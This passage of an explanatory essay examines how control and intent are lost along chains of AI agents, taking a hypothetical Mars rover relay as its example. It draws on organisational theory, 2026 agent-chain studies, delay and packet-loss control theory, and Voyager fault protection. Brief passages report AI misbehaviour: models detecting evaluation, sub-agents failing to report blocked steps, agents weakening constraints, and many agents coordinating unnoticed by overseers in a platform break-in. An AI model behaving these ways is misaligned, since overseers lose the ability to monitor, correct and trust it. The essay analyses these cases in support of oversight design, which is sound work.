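The compounding formula treats each loss as spread evenly over the remaining intent, but real losses may overlap. If all five nodes misread the same phrase in the same way, the later nodes lose nothing beyond what the ground planning agent already lost, and the total stays at 3%. If every node loses a different 3% of the original, the total is 15%.

The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because nodes built on the same AI model are likely to share some misreadings, which they can't catch by checking each other's work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying heavily on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure.

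Losses can also grow with depth. People distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, so damage at one step may lead to greater damage at the next. If the first handover loses 3% and each later one loses a percentage point more than the one before, five handovers lose about 23%. A single bad handover can also outweigh several good ones. Four handovers that lose 1% each and one that loses 30% together lose about 33%.

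*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates remedies in a version of Williamson's model with three to 11 levels. The remedies include mentoring, a second hierarchy alongside the first, and stronger ties between each superior and subordinate. Which one works best depends on the organisation's size and staff turnover. But where one unit's work depends on another's, the author considers uniformly high control across levels essential. The example mission is such a case, because the rover can't make up for a poor choice of sites by drilling carefully.

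Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors in check, so that firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. They are right about a subordinate who sees only the copy, but one who can also see the original can correct the copy.

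### Watching the subordinate

Williamson was mainly concerned with instructions that people misunderstand, but a subordinate may also understand an instruction and not bother to carry it out. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, found that this kind of loss of control may limit the size of a firm if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them. If they can't tell, the height of the hierarchy places no limit on the firm's size.

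Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this equates control with effort, when a manager must also direct the work. They also cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Their objection about effort is persuasive, but Calvo and Wellisz may still be right about the narrower problem of nodes cutting corners, which unpredictable checks can discourage. Such checks do little to help when a node works hard on the wrong instruction.

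Keeping the checks unpredictable could also be difficult. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which frontier language models detected that they were being evaluated. In the example mission, a surface coordinator with the orbiter's timetable would be able to predict when the orbiter could see the rover.

What a superior monitors matters as much as when they monitor it. The management researcher William Ouchi studied 215 departments, using 2,363 individual questionnaires, to compare *output control*, in which managers measure results, with *behaviour control*, in which they watch how people work. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels, and Ouchi's further analysis suggested that it depends on local conditions.

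The survey studied how people supervise each other, so it gives no value of ε for machines, but a similar difference seems likely in a chain of agents. "Bring back 12 samples" could pass through five handovers unchanged because a number is easy to copy and check. "Work in a way that keeps the channel useful for later scientists" would be harder to pass on, because each node has to decide what it means for its own job.

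A target can also be met without serving its purpose. The rover could return exactly 12 samples that are nearly identical. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone in the 1980s that had no transport because the local government hadn't provided any. The survey stopped after a few months of desk work, but the foreign experts were still there two or three years later. By then the organisation had long since lost control of the work, though it still controlled its spending. The two researchers, one of whom came across the project himself, think its planning and budget were probably in perfect order.

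### Does every organisation become uncontrollable?

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person in charge has too little reliable information to diagnose what is wrong and so can't fix it. They think this happens even in a stable environment where everyone is honest and willing.

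Their simulation follows one boss and one worker. The boss gives the worker orders and asks him questions, and both are only as good as what she already knows. Noise slightly garbles the orders, questions and answers. The worker also volunteers a little information, and the cycle repeats. They report ten runs of 100 decision periods each. In eight, control suddenly collapsed and didn't recover. In the other two it stayed high, but it collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer.

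In an earlier version of the model, control fluctuated but did not collapse. The researchers had assumed that the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions. They considered this unrealistic. Citing Bartlett's work and later memory experiments, they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, which "changed the behavior of the model drastically".

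How much information the boss loses depends heavily on that exponent. If she starts with 90% of the information she needs, and we ignore noise and the worker's extra information, an exponent of one keeps her at 90%, while an exponent of 1.2 leaves her with about 52% after ten rounds and less than 2% after 20. The experiments support the general idea that confusing messages are distorted more, but they don't establish this particular curve.

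The boss in the simulation also has almost no independent source of information. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn acknowledge that additional sources, such as works councils, can postpone the collapse, but insist that nothing can prevent it. They give no date by which it must happen, and they concede that this makes the claim impossible to falsify directly. They also say that the model proves nothing by itself. The model is weak evidence that a Mars mission must eventually lose control.

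The downward spiral is still a useful warning. A team that believes the rover is working on undisturbed ground will ask about its battery and drill, but probably not about fallen rock. The answers will be accurate and give the team no reason to ask anything else. Looking at raw pictures that nobody in the chain has selected could break the spiral.

### A node that rereads the mandate

Suppose that before losing contact, the team writes a *mandate*, a document that sets out the goals, limits, permitted actions and reserved decisions. One node keeps a copy and checks every plan against it. Assume this node loses 3% of the intent when it interprets the mandate but otherwise restores everything earlier nodes lost. Intent loss then depends on how many steps lie between the mandate and the rover.

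| Node that rereads the mandate | Steps from the mandate to the rover | Intent loss at the rover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14% |
| Deep-space relay | 4 | 11% |
| Mars orbiter | 3 | 9% |
| Surface coordinator | 2 | 6% |
| Rover | 1 | 3% |

The ground planning agent isn't in the table because it already gets its instructions directly from the team. Rereading helps most near the end of the chain, where it can repair more of the earlier losses. Having the rover reread gives the best figure, but the rover may lack the computing power or the wider view to judge a whole plan, so the surface coordinator could be the better choice. The figures also assume perfect repair, which is optimistic. If the coordinator restored only half of what the first four handovers had lost, the final loss would be about 9%.

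The data processing inequality doesn't rule out this repair, because the coordinator now gets information directly from the team as well as through the orbiter's message.

The fallen block shows what this could mean. Without a copy of the mandate, the ground planning agent turns the team's wishes into a line on a map and a short note explaining it. Link time is short, so the deep-space relay sends the map and holds the note for a later transmission. The orbiter plans around the line, the coordinator assigns a promising rock just south of it, and the rover contaminates the block. The relay left out only one sentence of a long plan, and an average value of ε would hide how much that sentence mattered.

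A copy of the mandate gives the coordinator the team's purpose, which is to keep the north bank's material clean for a later mission. If the orbiter's newest pictures show fresh debris at the foot of the bank, the coordinator can determine that the map no longer serves that purpose. It cancels the hole and asks the team what to do. To do this, it needs the pictures as well as the mandate, and the authority to refuse a job that the orbiter has assigned.

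Rereading can also go wrong when the team changes its mind. Suppose the scientists decide halfway through the season that one hole on the north bank is worth the contamination. A coordinator with only the old mandate would block this legitimate order. The team therefore needs a way to send dated, authenticated changes that the first three nodes pass on word for word, even if they are deciding relays for everything else.

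The coordinator also needs to distinguish lost intent from sensible adaptation. If the orbiter removes a site because a landslide has made it dangerous, the plan no longer matches the mandate, but the orbiter has done its job. It should send its reason with the change. The coordinator should report every correction to the team, because otherwise the team wouldn't see how unreliable the earlier nodes are.

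## What has been measured in agent chains and in their human supervisors

Nobody measured the 3% loss per handover, which is just a convenient figure for arithmetic. In 2026 several researchers measured how much is lost when language models pass text along a chain. The losses range from almost nothing to almost everything and seem to depend heavily on whether the agents copy the text or rework it.

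### Copying a message

The easiest job for a chain is to repeat a message in full. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used a program to write short work briefs, each containing twelve facts such as who owns a job, when it is due and what is forbidden. Each brief passed through six agents in turn. Each agent wrote it out in full for the next, which saw only that version. DeepSeek-v4-flash, a capable language model, then used each message to answer twelve questions, and a program checked the answers against the original facts.

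When the agents in the chain also ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every message format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for a home graphics card, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format. If each step lost the same share of the facts it received, the loss per step was under 0.5% with DeepSeek-v4-flash and between 3% and 8% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Spacecraft computers are often slow, so the smaller model's results may better predict how a node far from Earth would perform.

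However, the size of the loss varied between steps. When the small model wrote ordinary prose and was told to keep every name and number exact, 96% of the facts remained after the first step and 82% after the sixth. When it had to put the brief into JSON, a format with fixed, labelled fields, it lost 20% of the facts at the first step but only about five percentage points more over the next five. The compounding formula uses a constant loss per handover, so it does not fit this pattern. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the JSON once and weaker ones pass it on, but did not test this.

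The title refers to an experiment in which Zeng planted an error. After the third step in chains of the small model, a program replaced the job owner's name with a wrong one. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in unaltered copies of the chains. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The agents passed on what they received and corrected nothing, but nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so no agent could have known the right one. An error that clashed with other facts might not survive as often.

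Zeng told every agent to pass on everything, so they were close to forwarding relays. In one version, each agent running the capable model also had to work out which item was most urgent before rewriting the brief, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. No agent had to leave anything out, unlike the deep-space relay in the example mission, which has to when link time is short.

### Reworking a message

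*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports a much worse result. It compares one model with relays of several agents that received no extra information, using 200 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Arrangement (GPT-4.1 mini) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Two agents in a relay | 41.2% |
| Three agents | 43.5% |
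| Five agents | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the five-agent relay did no better than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the second agent, and the third caused no further drop. Zeng attributes such collapses to agents transforming the content instead of repeating it. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the cause. What the agents send clearly affects their accuracy. In a variant that Ao and colleagues call "posterior", meaning the probabilities of the possible answers given the evidence, three agents got 75.2% right.

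Their theory gives a more careful account of length than these percentages do. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the original evidence and M₁ to M_L the successive messages. If the last agent reports probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them, the expected loss from the whole chain is

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

Each term is the amount of information about the answer lost from one message to the next. A term can be zero but not negative, so a longer chain does not necessarily lose more.

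A second reader helps only by adding information or making better use of what is there, as the data processing inequality would suggest. In another experiment, Ao and colleagues had a planning agent propose eight service assignments from limited reports, and five were right. A reviewing agent with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could open the source records got all eight. Eight cases are very few, but the researchers calculated that the first reviewer had made the best possible decisions from its reports. This supports giving the surface coordinator the mandate and the orbiter's pictures.

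### One model editing the same document

The best-known figure for damage through delegation comes from an experiment that had no chain of command. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked a model to make a complicated change to a real document and then, in a fresh session, to undo it. For example, the model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original. They ran ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, with documents from 52 fields of work and 19 models.

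The three leading models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, degraded the documents by 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Gemini, the best overall, met the researchers' standard of 98% intact in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tools for reading, writing and running files didn't help the four models that tried them, although the researchers used only a basic set-up.

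In this experiment one model repeatedly worked on its own output and received every instruction directly, whereas in a delegation chain the instructions pass through other nodes. The 25% figure therefore measures damage to the work and can't be used to estimate intent loss. It is more relevant to a rover that keeps updating its own map for a season than to orders passed through five nodes.

Extrapolating from a short test is still risky. Gemini lost 3.2% of the content in its first round trip. At that rate it would have lost about 28% after ten, but it lost 19%. GPT 5.4 would have lost about 44% but lost 28.5%. Losses slowed, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document went first. Models that perform equally well at first can also differ widely later, so a mission team that tests its nodes for a week could easily choose the wrong model to run for a year. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both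 had about 91% of the content intact after two interactions, but after 20, GPT 5 had 48% and Kimi K2.5 had 64%.

### Handing over what an agent has learned

On a mission that runs for years, nodes also have to pass on what they learn after launch. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. An agent that knew nothing failed, but one given the rules in 300 characters almost always succeeded, so a note of that length could hold everything an agent needed.

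Liu then set up a true chain of eight agents. Each played the game once, from a new starting position, and left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. All six models did worse in the chain. The share of learning lost ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. After eight agents, a typical chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four games.

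To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could see. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in the second half of each run, on the ten games where its chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each agent writes a note from the last note and its own game | 1.65 |
| Each agent writes a note of the same length from the full record of all games | 3.47 |
| Each agent receives the full record and no note | 4.29 |
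| One agent plays every game | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played, so changing agents did no harm. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered about 60% of this model's loss.

Liu explains that a note holds what its writer has already worked out. Suppose the rover's drill slips on three similar rocks in one season. Each slip looks like bad luck at the time, so no summary mentions it, and nobody can later connect the three. The notes in the experiment show the same pattern. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a note left a rule out, the next one included it only 14% of the time, and 60% of false statements were repeated in the next note.

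Giving the writer better instructions made little difference, even when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes helped, and so did keeping the raw record for whoever writes the next summary, which takes more storage but doesn't lengthen the message. In the example mission, that would favour writing the rover's summaries on the rover, where the full record is, rather than having each node up the line condense the previous node's report.

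The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that real work would show losses of the same size. The agents also succeeded one another in the same job, so the experiment measures how knowledge passes from one agent to its successor, not what happens to a superior's orders as they pass down a chain of command.

### Rules that turn into suggestions

A short rule can survive in a message and still lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways in which this can happen when one agent hands a fixed restriction to another. Applied to the north bank, they would look like this:

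- A summary turns "do not drill" into a caveat about drilling with care.
- Several nodes describe a hole as low-risk until one node's objection looks like part of a consensus.
- The message puts the drilling plan and its deadline before the ban, so the ban reads like a small change to work already under way.
- A node passes an unanswered request for approval down the chain, and a named person's duty becomes an optional check.
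- Permission for an earlier, similar hole takes the place of permission for this one.

This can happen without an attacker or a faulty radio. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites several studies from that year which found that groups of agents lose constraints when they divide up a task, even with nobody trying to interfere. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they can prove who sent a message but not that it still says what the team meant. The paper also describes an experiment in which shortening an agent's working context dropped side constraints and a separate channel for constraints restored them. That is a reason to send the north bank rule to the rover word for word, separately from the plan that the other nodes rewrite.

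### Failures that nobody reports upward

Superiors in a chain depend on what their subordinates report back. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrating agent that had to send each question to a sub-agent. Four models answered factual questions, such as what year a book came out or how much a country's economy grew. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, the single agent got 75% right on average and the delegating pair got 66%. On older facts, the two did equally well.

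Some answers were wrong because the instruction passed to a sub-agent no longer matched what the user wanted. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015 for the song, and the user got a wrong date.

Sub-agents did not report some other failures to the orchestrator. In one case the orchestrator told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't mention the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into it. When a website refused access, the single agent still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. The single agent could see the error message and try another source, whereas the orchestrator saw only the sub-agent's final answer. Part of the gap may have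 other causes, because the delegating agents also ran into blocked pages more often.

Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains. An orchestrator can also disregard a good report. One sub-agent correctly gave a book's year as 2016, but the orchestrator decided from memory that it was 2022.

These set-ups had a single level of delegation between agents. In the example mission, a report from the rover passes through four other nodes before it reaches Earth. If the drill jams at the chosen rock and the rover samples another one, "sample collected" is true but omits the change of rock, which is what the scientists most need to know. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test whether more levels would make such omissions more common, though each level adds another agent that could leave out a detail.

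### What supervisors can keep hold of

There is less evidence about human supervisors. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) followed a woman with no formal software training who ran a healthcare practice's software platform. AI agents wrote the platform's code, and other agents reviewed it. The researchers interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records.

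She couldn't check the code line by line, so she kept control at a few points where the agents' work would last or have consequences. She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result on a private test version, and decided what went live and which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. The agents had no access to live data. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is control, because nothing reached the practice until she agreed to it.

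It worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. For the rest she depended on automated checks, several of which failed without warning. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nobody received an alert. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks were not counted. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

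The operator had faults recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Her checks covered 69 of 84 items drawn from outside security standards and rules that had not been used to write the checks. That is impressive for somebody without training, though it doesn't prove that the platform was secure. The case involves one operator who helped build the system she was judging, and it has no comparison group. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

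A Mars team could apply the same principle by delegating the driving and keeping control of the drilling, but it would be harder in practice. The operator could leave a feature on the test version until she was satisfied, and she could check the live platform whenever she liked. The team on Earth has to judge a drill site from whatever four other nodes selected and sent.

The amount of work is a problem even when people can see all of it. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. They also cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. The advantage had largely disappeared when the same people extended the work without an agent. Supervisors who lose understanding also become worse at oversight, and the tracing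 condition becomes harder to meet.

Asking people to approve more things may not solve the problem. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated approval requests can burden users, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, and they give no figure for how many requests it takes before people stop reading them or how many agents one person can supervise.

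Ao and colleagues propose that an agent should refer a decision to a person when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the expected loss from human review, which includes delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. Under this rule, a tired reviewer would get fewer cases because she makes more mistakes. The rule works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of being wrong, which an orchestrator can't do if it receives no report of a failed search.

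Watching agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The report is evidence that many agents can coordinate without their overseers noticing.

### No measurements over years

The chains in these experiments had at most eight agents, and the longest series of edits had 20 interactions. The software case lasted longer, at six months, but a person decided what went live the whole time. None of the studies follows decision-making relays for years or through long periods when nobody can reach them.

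In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research on AI agents available by the end of August 2026 and found the same imbalance more widely. There is good evidence that agents can operate a growing range of tools and machines, but weaker evidence that they recover safely from failures, stay within their authority and produce results that others can verify. Experiments with robots and automated laboratories show that the machines can do bounded tasks, but not that they can be left alone in an open environment.

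Zhu and Cai also warn that the length of the tasks an AI system can complete does not show how long it can safely be left unattended. Researchers often describe a system's ability by how long its tasks would take a person, and that figure has risen quickly. But a system that can complete a week of human work half the time, under clean conditions, may still be unsafe to leave unattended for a week. For the example mission, we lack a measurement of what happens to the north bank rule after several seasons, when the nodes have rewritten their plans hundreds of times and dust and wear have changed what the rover can do.

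## What delay and lost contact do to control

A team can also lose control of a rover even when every handover goes well. Suppose the rover in the example mission receives the team's mandate word for word and understands it perfectly. A year later, part of the north bank has collapsed and one wheel has worn out. The rover still knows what the team meant, but the ground and the rover itself have changed since the team wrote its instructions.

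How much intent is lost in handovers depends on how many times agents pass a task on and how they change it. Loss over time depends on how old each side's information is and how fast the situation changes. Either can happen without the other, though the example mission has both. Five software agents in one data centre can garble a request within seconds. Voyager 1 has no chain of agents between it and its team, but NASA says commands took 22.5 hours to reach it when one of its computers began returning unusable data.

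### Correcting an old error

Engineers use the word *feedback* for a loop in which somebody measures an error, corrects it and measures again. Suppose the team controls the heater for the rover's battery from Earth, and let x be the difference between the battery's temperature and the target. If the correction is proportional to the error and there is no delay, then

dx/dt = −k·x(t)

and the error shrinks smoothly. The number k is the strength of the correction. Its inverse, 1/k, is the *time constant*, the time in which the error falls to about 37% of its starting size.

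Now let each correction respond to the error as it was a time τ earlier:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

If the battery is ten degrees too cold, the team turns up the heat. Throughout the delay, the team still sees a cold battery and keeps heating it. By the time the readings improve, the battery may be too hot, and the team then overcorrects in the other direction.

These swings die out if the product kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if it is above. At the boundary they continue forever at the same size, as a wave cos(ωt). Substituting that wave into the equation gives ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2.

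When Mars is farthest away, a signal takes 24 minutes each way, so τ is 48 minutes. The time constant must exceed 2 × 48/π, or about 31 minutes. A correction that barely exceeds this limit still swings for a long time. To reach the target without overshooting, the team must keep kτ at or below 1/e, which means a time constant of at least about 130 minutes.

These figures apply to a battery that stays at the same temperature if left alone. The team has less margin when the error grows by itself. With a 48-minute delay, no correction of this simple kind can stabilise an error that doubles in less than about 33 minutes. The team can therefore manage the rover's plan for the season from Earth, but the rover has to correct a sliding wheel itself.

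People may do worse than the equation predicts, because it assumes that a controller responds to every error in the same way. In *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, Mavrakis, Law and Shum cite research on the International Space Station in which 50-second delays worsened astronauts' performance, stress and mood. In simulated missions on Earth, longer delays also increased mission control's workload and stress and led to failed tasks. Crews sometimes didn't confirm receiving commands.

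### Predicting what the team can't yet see

The team can do better by using its record of the heating commands it sent in the last 48 minutes. It can add their expected effect to the latest measurement to estimate how warm the battery will be when the next command arrives. If the team corrects the predicted error and its model is exact, the limit on kτ disappears, and it can correct as strongly as it likes without causing growing swings.

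Prediction doesn't shorten the wait after a surprise. If a heater fails at noon, the team finds out 24 minutes later, and its response takes another 24 minutes to arrive. The model also has to be accurate enough. In this simple example, strong corrections again produce growing swings if the heater warms the battery more than twice as much as the model predicts. The team would do better to correct gently until it has checked its model against new measurements, which also takes time.

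Missions already use detailed models of this kind, such as the virtual replica on which JPL engineers checked the AI-planned drives. Mavrakis and colleagues suggest putting such replicas on board, so that astronauts can test a repair without waiting for Earth. An onboard replica can make better predictions because it can use fresh data. But whoever acts on those predictions is then also on board, and in an uncrewed chain that would be one of the nodes. The mission controls its machines better, but people on Earth make fewer of the decisions.

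### When messages go missing

In the cases discussed so far, every message arrives, though late. Radio links also lose messages, and a long run of losses can do more damage than a steady delay.

Suppose the battery has a fault that makes its temperature run away, so that any error in the team's estimate grows by a factor a at each step without a report. A report that arrives brings the error back down to its normal size. After j missed reports in a row, the squared error is a^(2j) times as large. If each report goes missing with probability q, the chance of j misses in a row is q^j. The average squared error is therefore a sum of terms proportional to (q·a²)^j, and this sum is finite only if q·a² is less than one. In other words, reports must arrive with a probability above

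1 − 1/a²

Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, credit this threshold to Sinopoli and colleagues (2004). The required probability is higher for some systems with several interacting quantities.

If the error grows by 20% per step (a = 1.2), at least 31% of the reports have to get through. Below that, the team's estimate may still be good on most days, but rare long gaps produce errors so large that the average error grows without limit.

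Reports from the rover may also have to pass through relays to reach Earth. A *memoryless* relay forwards what it has just received and sends nothing if nothing came, so a report arrives only if every link works in turn. If each link succeeds 80% of the time, five links deliver 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the reports, which is just enough. Six links deliver 26%, which is too little. The example mission has four relays and therefore five links, so it would pass, but adding a fifth relay would make it fail. In this case the length of the chain alone can stop the team from keeping track of the rover, even though no relay changes any message.

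### Relays with a memory

A relay can keep information from the messages it passes on. In *Data Transmission over Networks for Estimation and Control* (2009), Gupta, Dana and colleagues worked out what each node in a network should do if it has some memory and processing power.

The rover, which has the sensor, combines all its measurements into a best estimate of the battery's condition and adds a time stamp. At each step, every relay compares the estimates it has received with the one it holds and keeps the newest. It uses a model of the battery to bring that estimate forward by one step and sends it on. If a link fails, the relay tries again at the next step with an updated estimate. The information can therefore cross the chain one link at a time, whereas a chain without memory needs every link to work in succession.

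When relays have memory, a chain of any finite length keeps the average squared error bounded as long as p·a² is less than one for each link, where p is the share of messages that link loses and a is the growth factor. At a 20% loss and a growth factor of 1.2, the product is 0.29. With the same growth factor, every link could lose up to 69% of its messages and the error would stay bounded. If five links each lose 20%, relays with memory can keep the error bounded for growth factors up to about 2.23, compared with 1.22 for memoryless relays.

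The result comes with conditions:

- The process is linear, meaning that effects add up in proportion, and every relay has the right model of it.
- A message arrives intact or not at all, and it is large enough to carry the estimate precisely.
- Losses are independent from one step to the next and from one link to another.
- The controller knows which commands the machine carried out. If those commands also travel over an unreliable link, the machine has to confirm the ones it receives.

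Extra links still reduce accuracy. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, each link in this example multiplies the average squared error by at least 1.6, so after five links it is at least 11 times as large as at the rover. The error stays bounded, but it can be too large for practical use.

Independence is the least realistic of these conditions for a space mission, because outages come in blocks. An orbiter disappears behind the planet, or another mission takes the antenna for a week. Gupta and colleagues extend the analysis to links that tend to stay broken once they break. Whether a link passes the test then depends on how quickly it recovers, not on how often it works on average. A link that works 95% of the time loses far fewer messages than the 80% links above, but with a growth factor of 1.2 it would fail the test if it had only a 10% chance of recovering at each step of an outage.

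A second route can reduce the number of lost messages. If two orbiters each lose 20% of the rover's messages and their failures are unrelated, both lose the same message only 4% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the orbiters share a design fault or wait for the same antenna.

Relays with memory are a limited kind of deciding relay, and their added capability preserves control because their designers agreed beforehand on what to estimate and how to update it. Under the conditions above, one up-to-date estimate is as useful to the team as all the measurements behind it. *State Estimation over Broadcast and Multi-Access Channels in an Unreliable Regime* (2023) likewise notes that sending the best estimate at every step gives the receiver the most information possible.

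Nobody has a comparable formula for summarizing what a team wants, so the relays could process temperatures and positions but should pass on the north bank rule word for word.

### Right when sent, wrong on arrival

Suppose the team tells the rover to drive five metres forward and drill. While the command is on its way, the ground starts to slip and the rover moves three metres sideways to safety, as its mandate allows. The command then arrives intact and from the right sender, but following it would make the rover drill in the wrong place.

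The Internet Engineering Task Force's Bundle Protocol is a standard for getting messages through space networks despite long delays and broken links. Relays store data until the next link opens, and a message can expire if it waits too long. But as Eurasia Review points out, a command that arrives before it expires may no longer suit the spacecraft's state. A command's age is a poor guide to whether it still applies, since the drilling command became wrong within minutes, while the rule about the north bank should hold for the whole mission.

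Methods that guarantee delivery can hinder control. Hespanha and Mesquita note that ordinary internet protocols resend lost data until it arrives, which is generally not useful in a control loop because the data is old by then. They describe an alternative in which each message contains a series of future commands, so the machine can use the commands it already has if the next message is lost. Because these commands are chosen in advance, they work only as long as the situation develops roughly as expected.

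The team could also attach a condition to each command, such as "drill only if you are within half a metre of this position". The rover would then reject the stale order. But somebody has to guess which conditions will matter, and a list that covers everything would stop the rover from doing much.

Eurasia Review therefore recommends that whenever contact returns, the team and the spacecraft compare their records of the spacecraft's state before any new command with serious consequences takes effect. They would establish which commands the spacecraft executed or rejected, which permissions have expired, how it is now configured, and whether old instructions conflict with what it has done since.

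Control theory supports the first item on that list. Without confirmations, the team doesn't know which of its commands took effect. Each unconfirmed command doubles the number of possible histories, so after ten there are 1,024. Hespanha and Mesquita explain that designing the estimate and the control separately is then no longer optimal, and that both become much harder to compute.

A chain complicates the comparison, because old orders may be waiting at several nodes. The team's record of the rover's position could match the rover's own exactly, and the rover could still drive off an hour later on an order that the deep-space relay had stored before the outage. One remedy is to number the plans and have every node discard anything with a lower number than the highest it has seen.

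Voyager's team took this kind of care in October 2024. Voyager 1's *fault protection*, the onboard software that responds to problems without waiting for Earth, had shut off the main transmitter. The team lost contact on October 19 and restored it on October 24 through a weaker transmitter that had not operated since 1981, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter*. Engineers detected the weaker signal on October 22. They did not yet know what had triggered the shutdown, so they sent a command to confirm that the backup was working rather than order the main transmitter back on at once, according to a NASA statement quoted in ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*.

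Getting both sides to agree again can take much longer than five days. In 2010 a single bit flipped in one of Voyager 2's computers. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, reports that the team needed about two weeks to get engineering data back and another two to get science data. The fault had also delayed part of the spacecraft's schedule by two hours, 35 minutes and 12 seconds, so it was carrying out some instructions at the wrong time, although the instructions themselves were still correct. Engineers took another four and a half months to bring the two onboard clocks back into step.

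### A timer that counts silence

A spacecraft that receives no commands can't determine whether its team has sent none or its receiver has failed. Many missions therefore use a *command-loss timer*, which counts the time since the last command arrived and starts a planned response when it reaches a set value.

According to Matsumoto, a JPL engineer responsible for Voyager's fault protection, that value was six weeks for both Voyagers as of 2016. Each week the flight team tried to send a command that reset the timer, but it could do so only when an antenna was free. It usually had no antenna time to receive confirmation, so it checked later from the spacecraft's status data.

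If the six weeks run out, the software acts as if a fault on board is blocking commands. It switches between alternative pieces of hardware that could be responsible, pausing after each switch long enough for the team to try to make contact. It also puts the spacecraft into a lower-power state.

If Voyager still can't receive anything, a second program, the Backup Mission Load, takes over. It changes the regular schedule so that the spacecraft keeps collecting and sending data in a reduced form. Engineers first installed it on Voyager 2 after that spacecraft's backup receiver failed in 1978, and later installed a version on Voyager 1. As of 2016, neither spacecraft had needed it. The team was then planning to add a list of dates on which the program would shut down instruments and heaters as power declined. The team could revise that list as long as it could still send commands.

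JPL's flight team makes these choices and has changed them as the mission has aged. During the planetary flybys, one error routine put the spacecraft into a quiet state to wait for help. That became impractical as signals took longer and the staff shrank from about 50 people to the equivalent of 12. In 1995, engineers wrote a change that restarts some critical functions automatically. Voyager 1 first needed it in 2014, and it worked as designed. The team also extended another timer, which turns the spacecraft towards the Sun, from two days to 30.

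The length of a timer is a compromise, because a short one could make a healthy spacecraft start switching hardware when the antennas are busy for a week, while a long one might leave a spacecraft with a dead receiver doing nothing to repair it for weeks. A team can also prepare for a loss of contact that it knows is coming. In 2025, JPL's engineers revived thrusters on Voyager 1 that they had considered unusable for decades. They wanted to finish before the antenna that sends the spacecraft's commands went offline for upgrades, as JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) reports.

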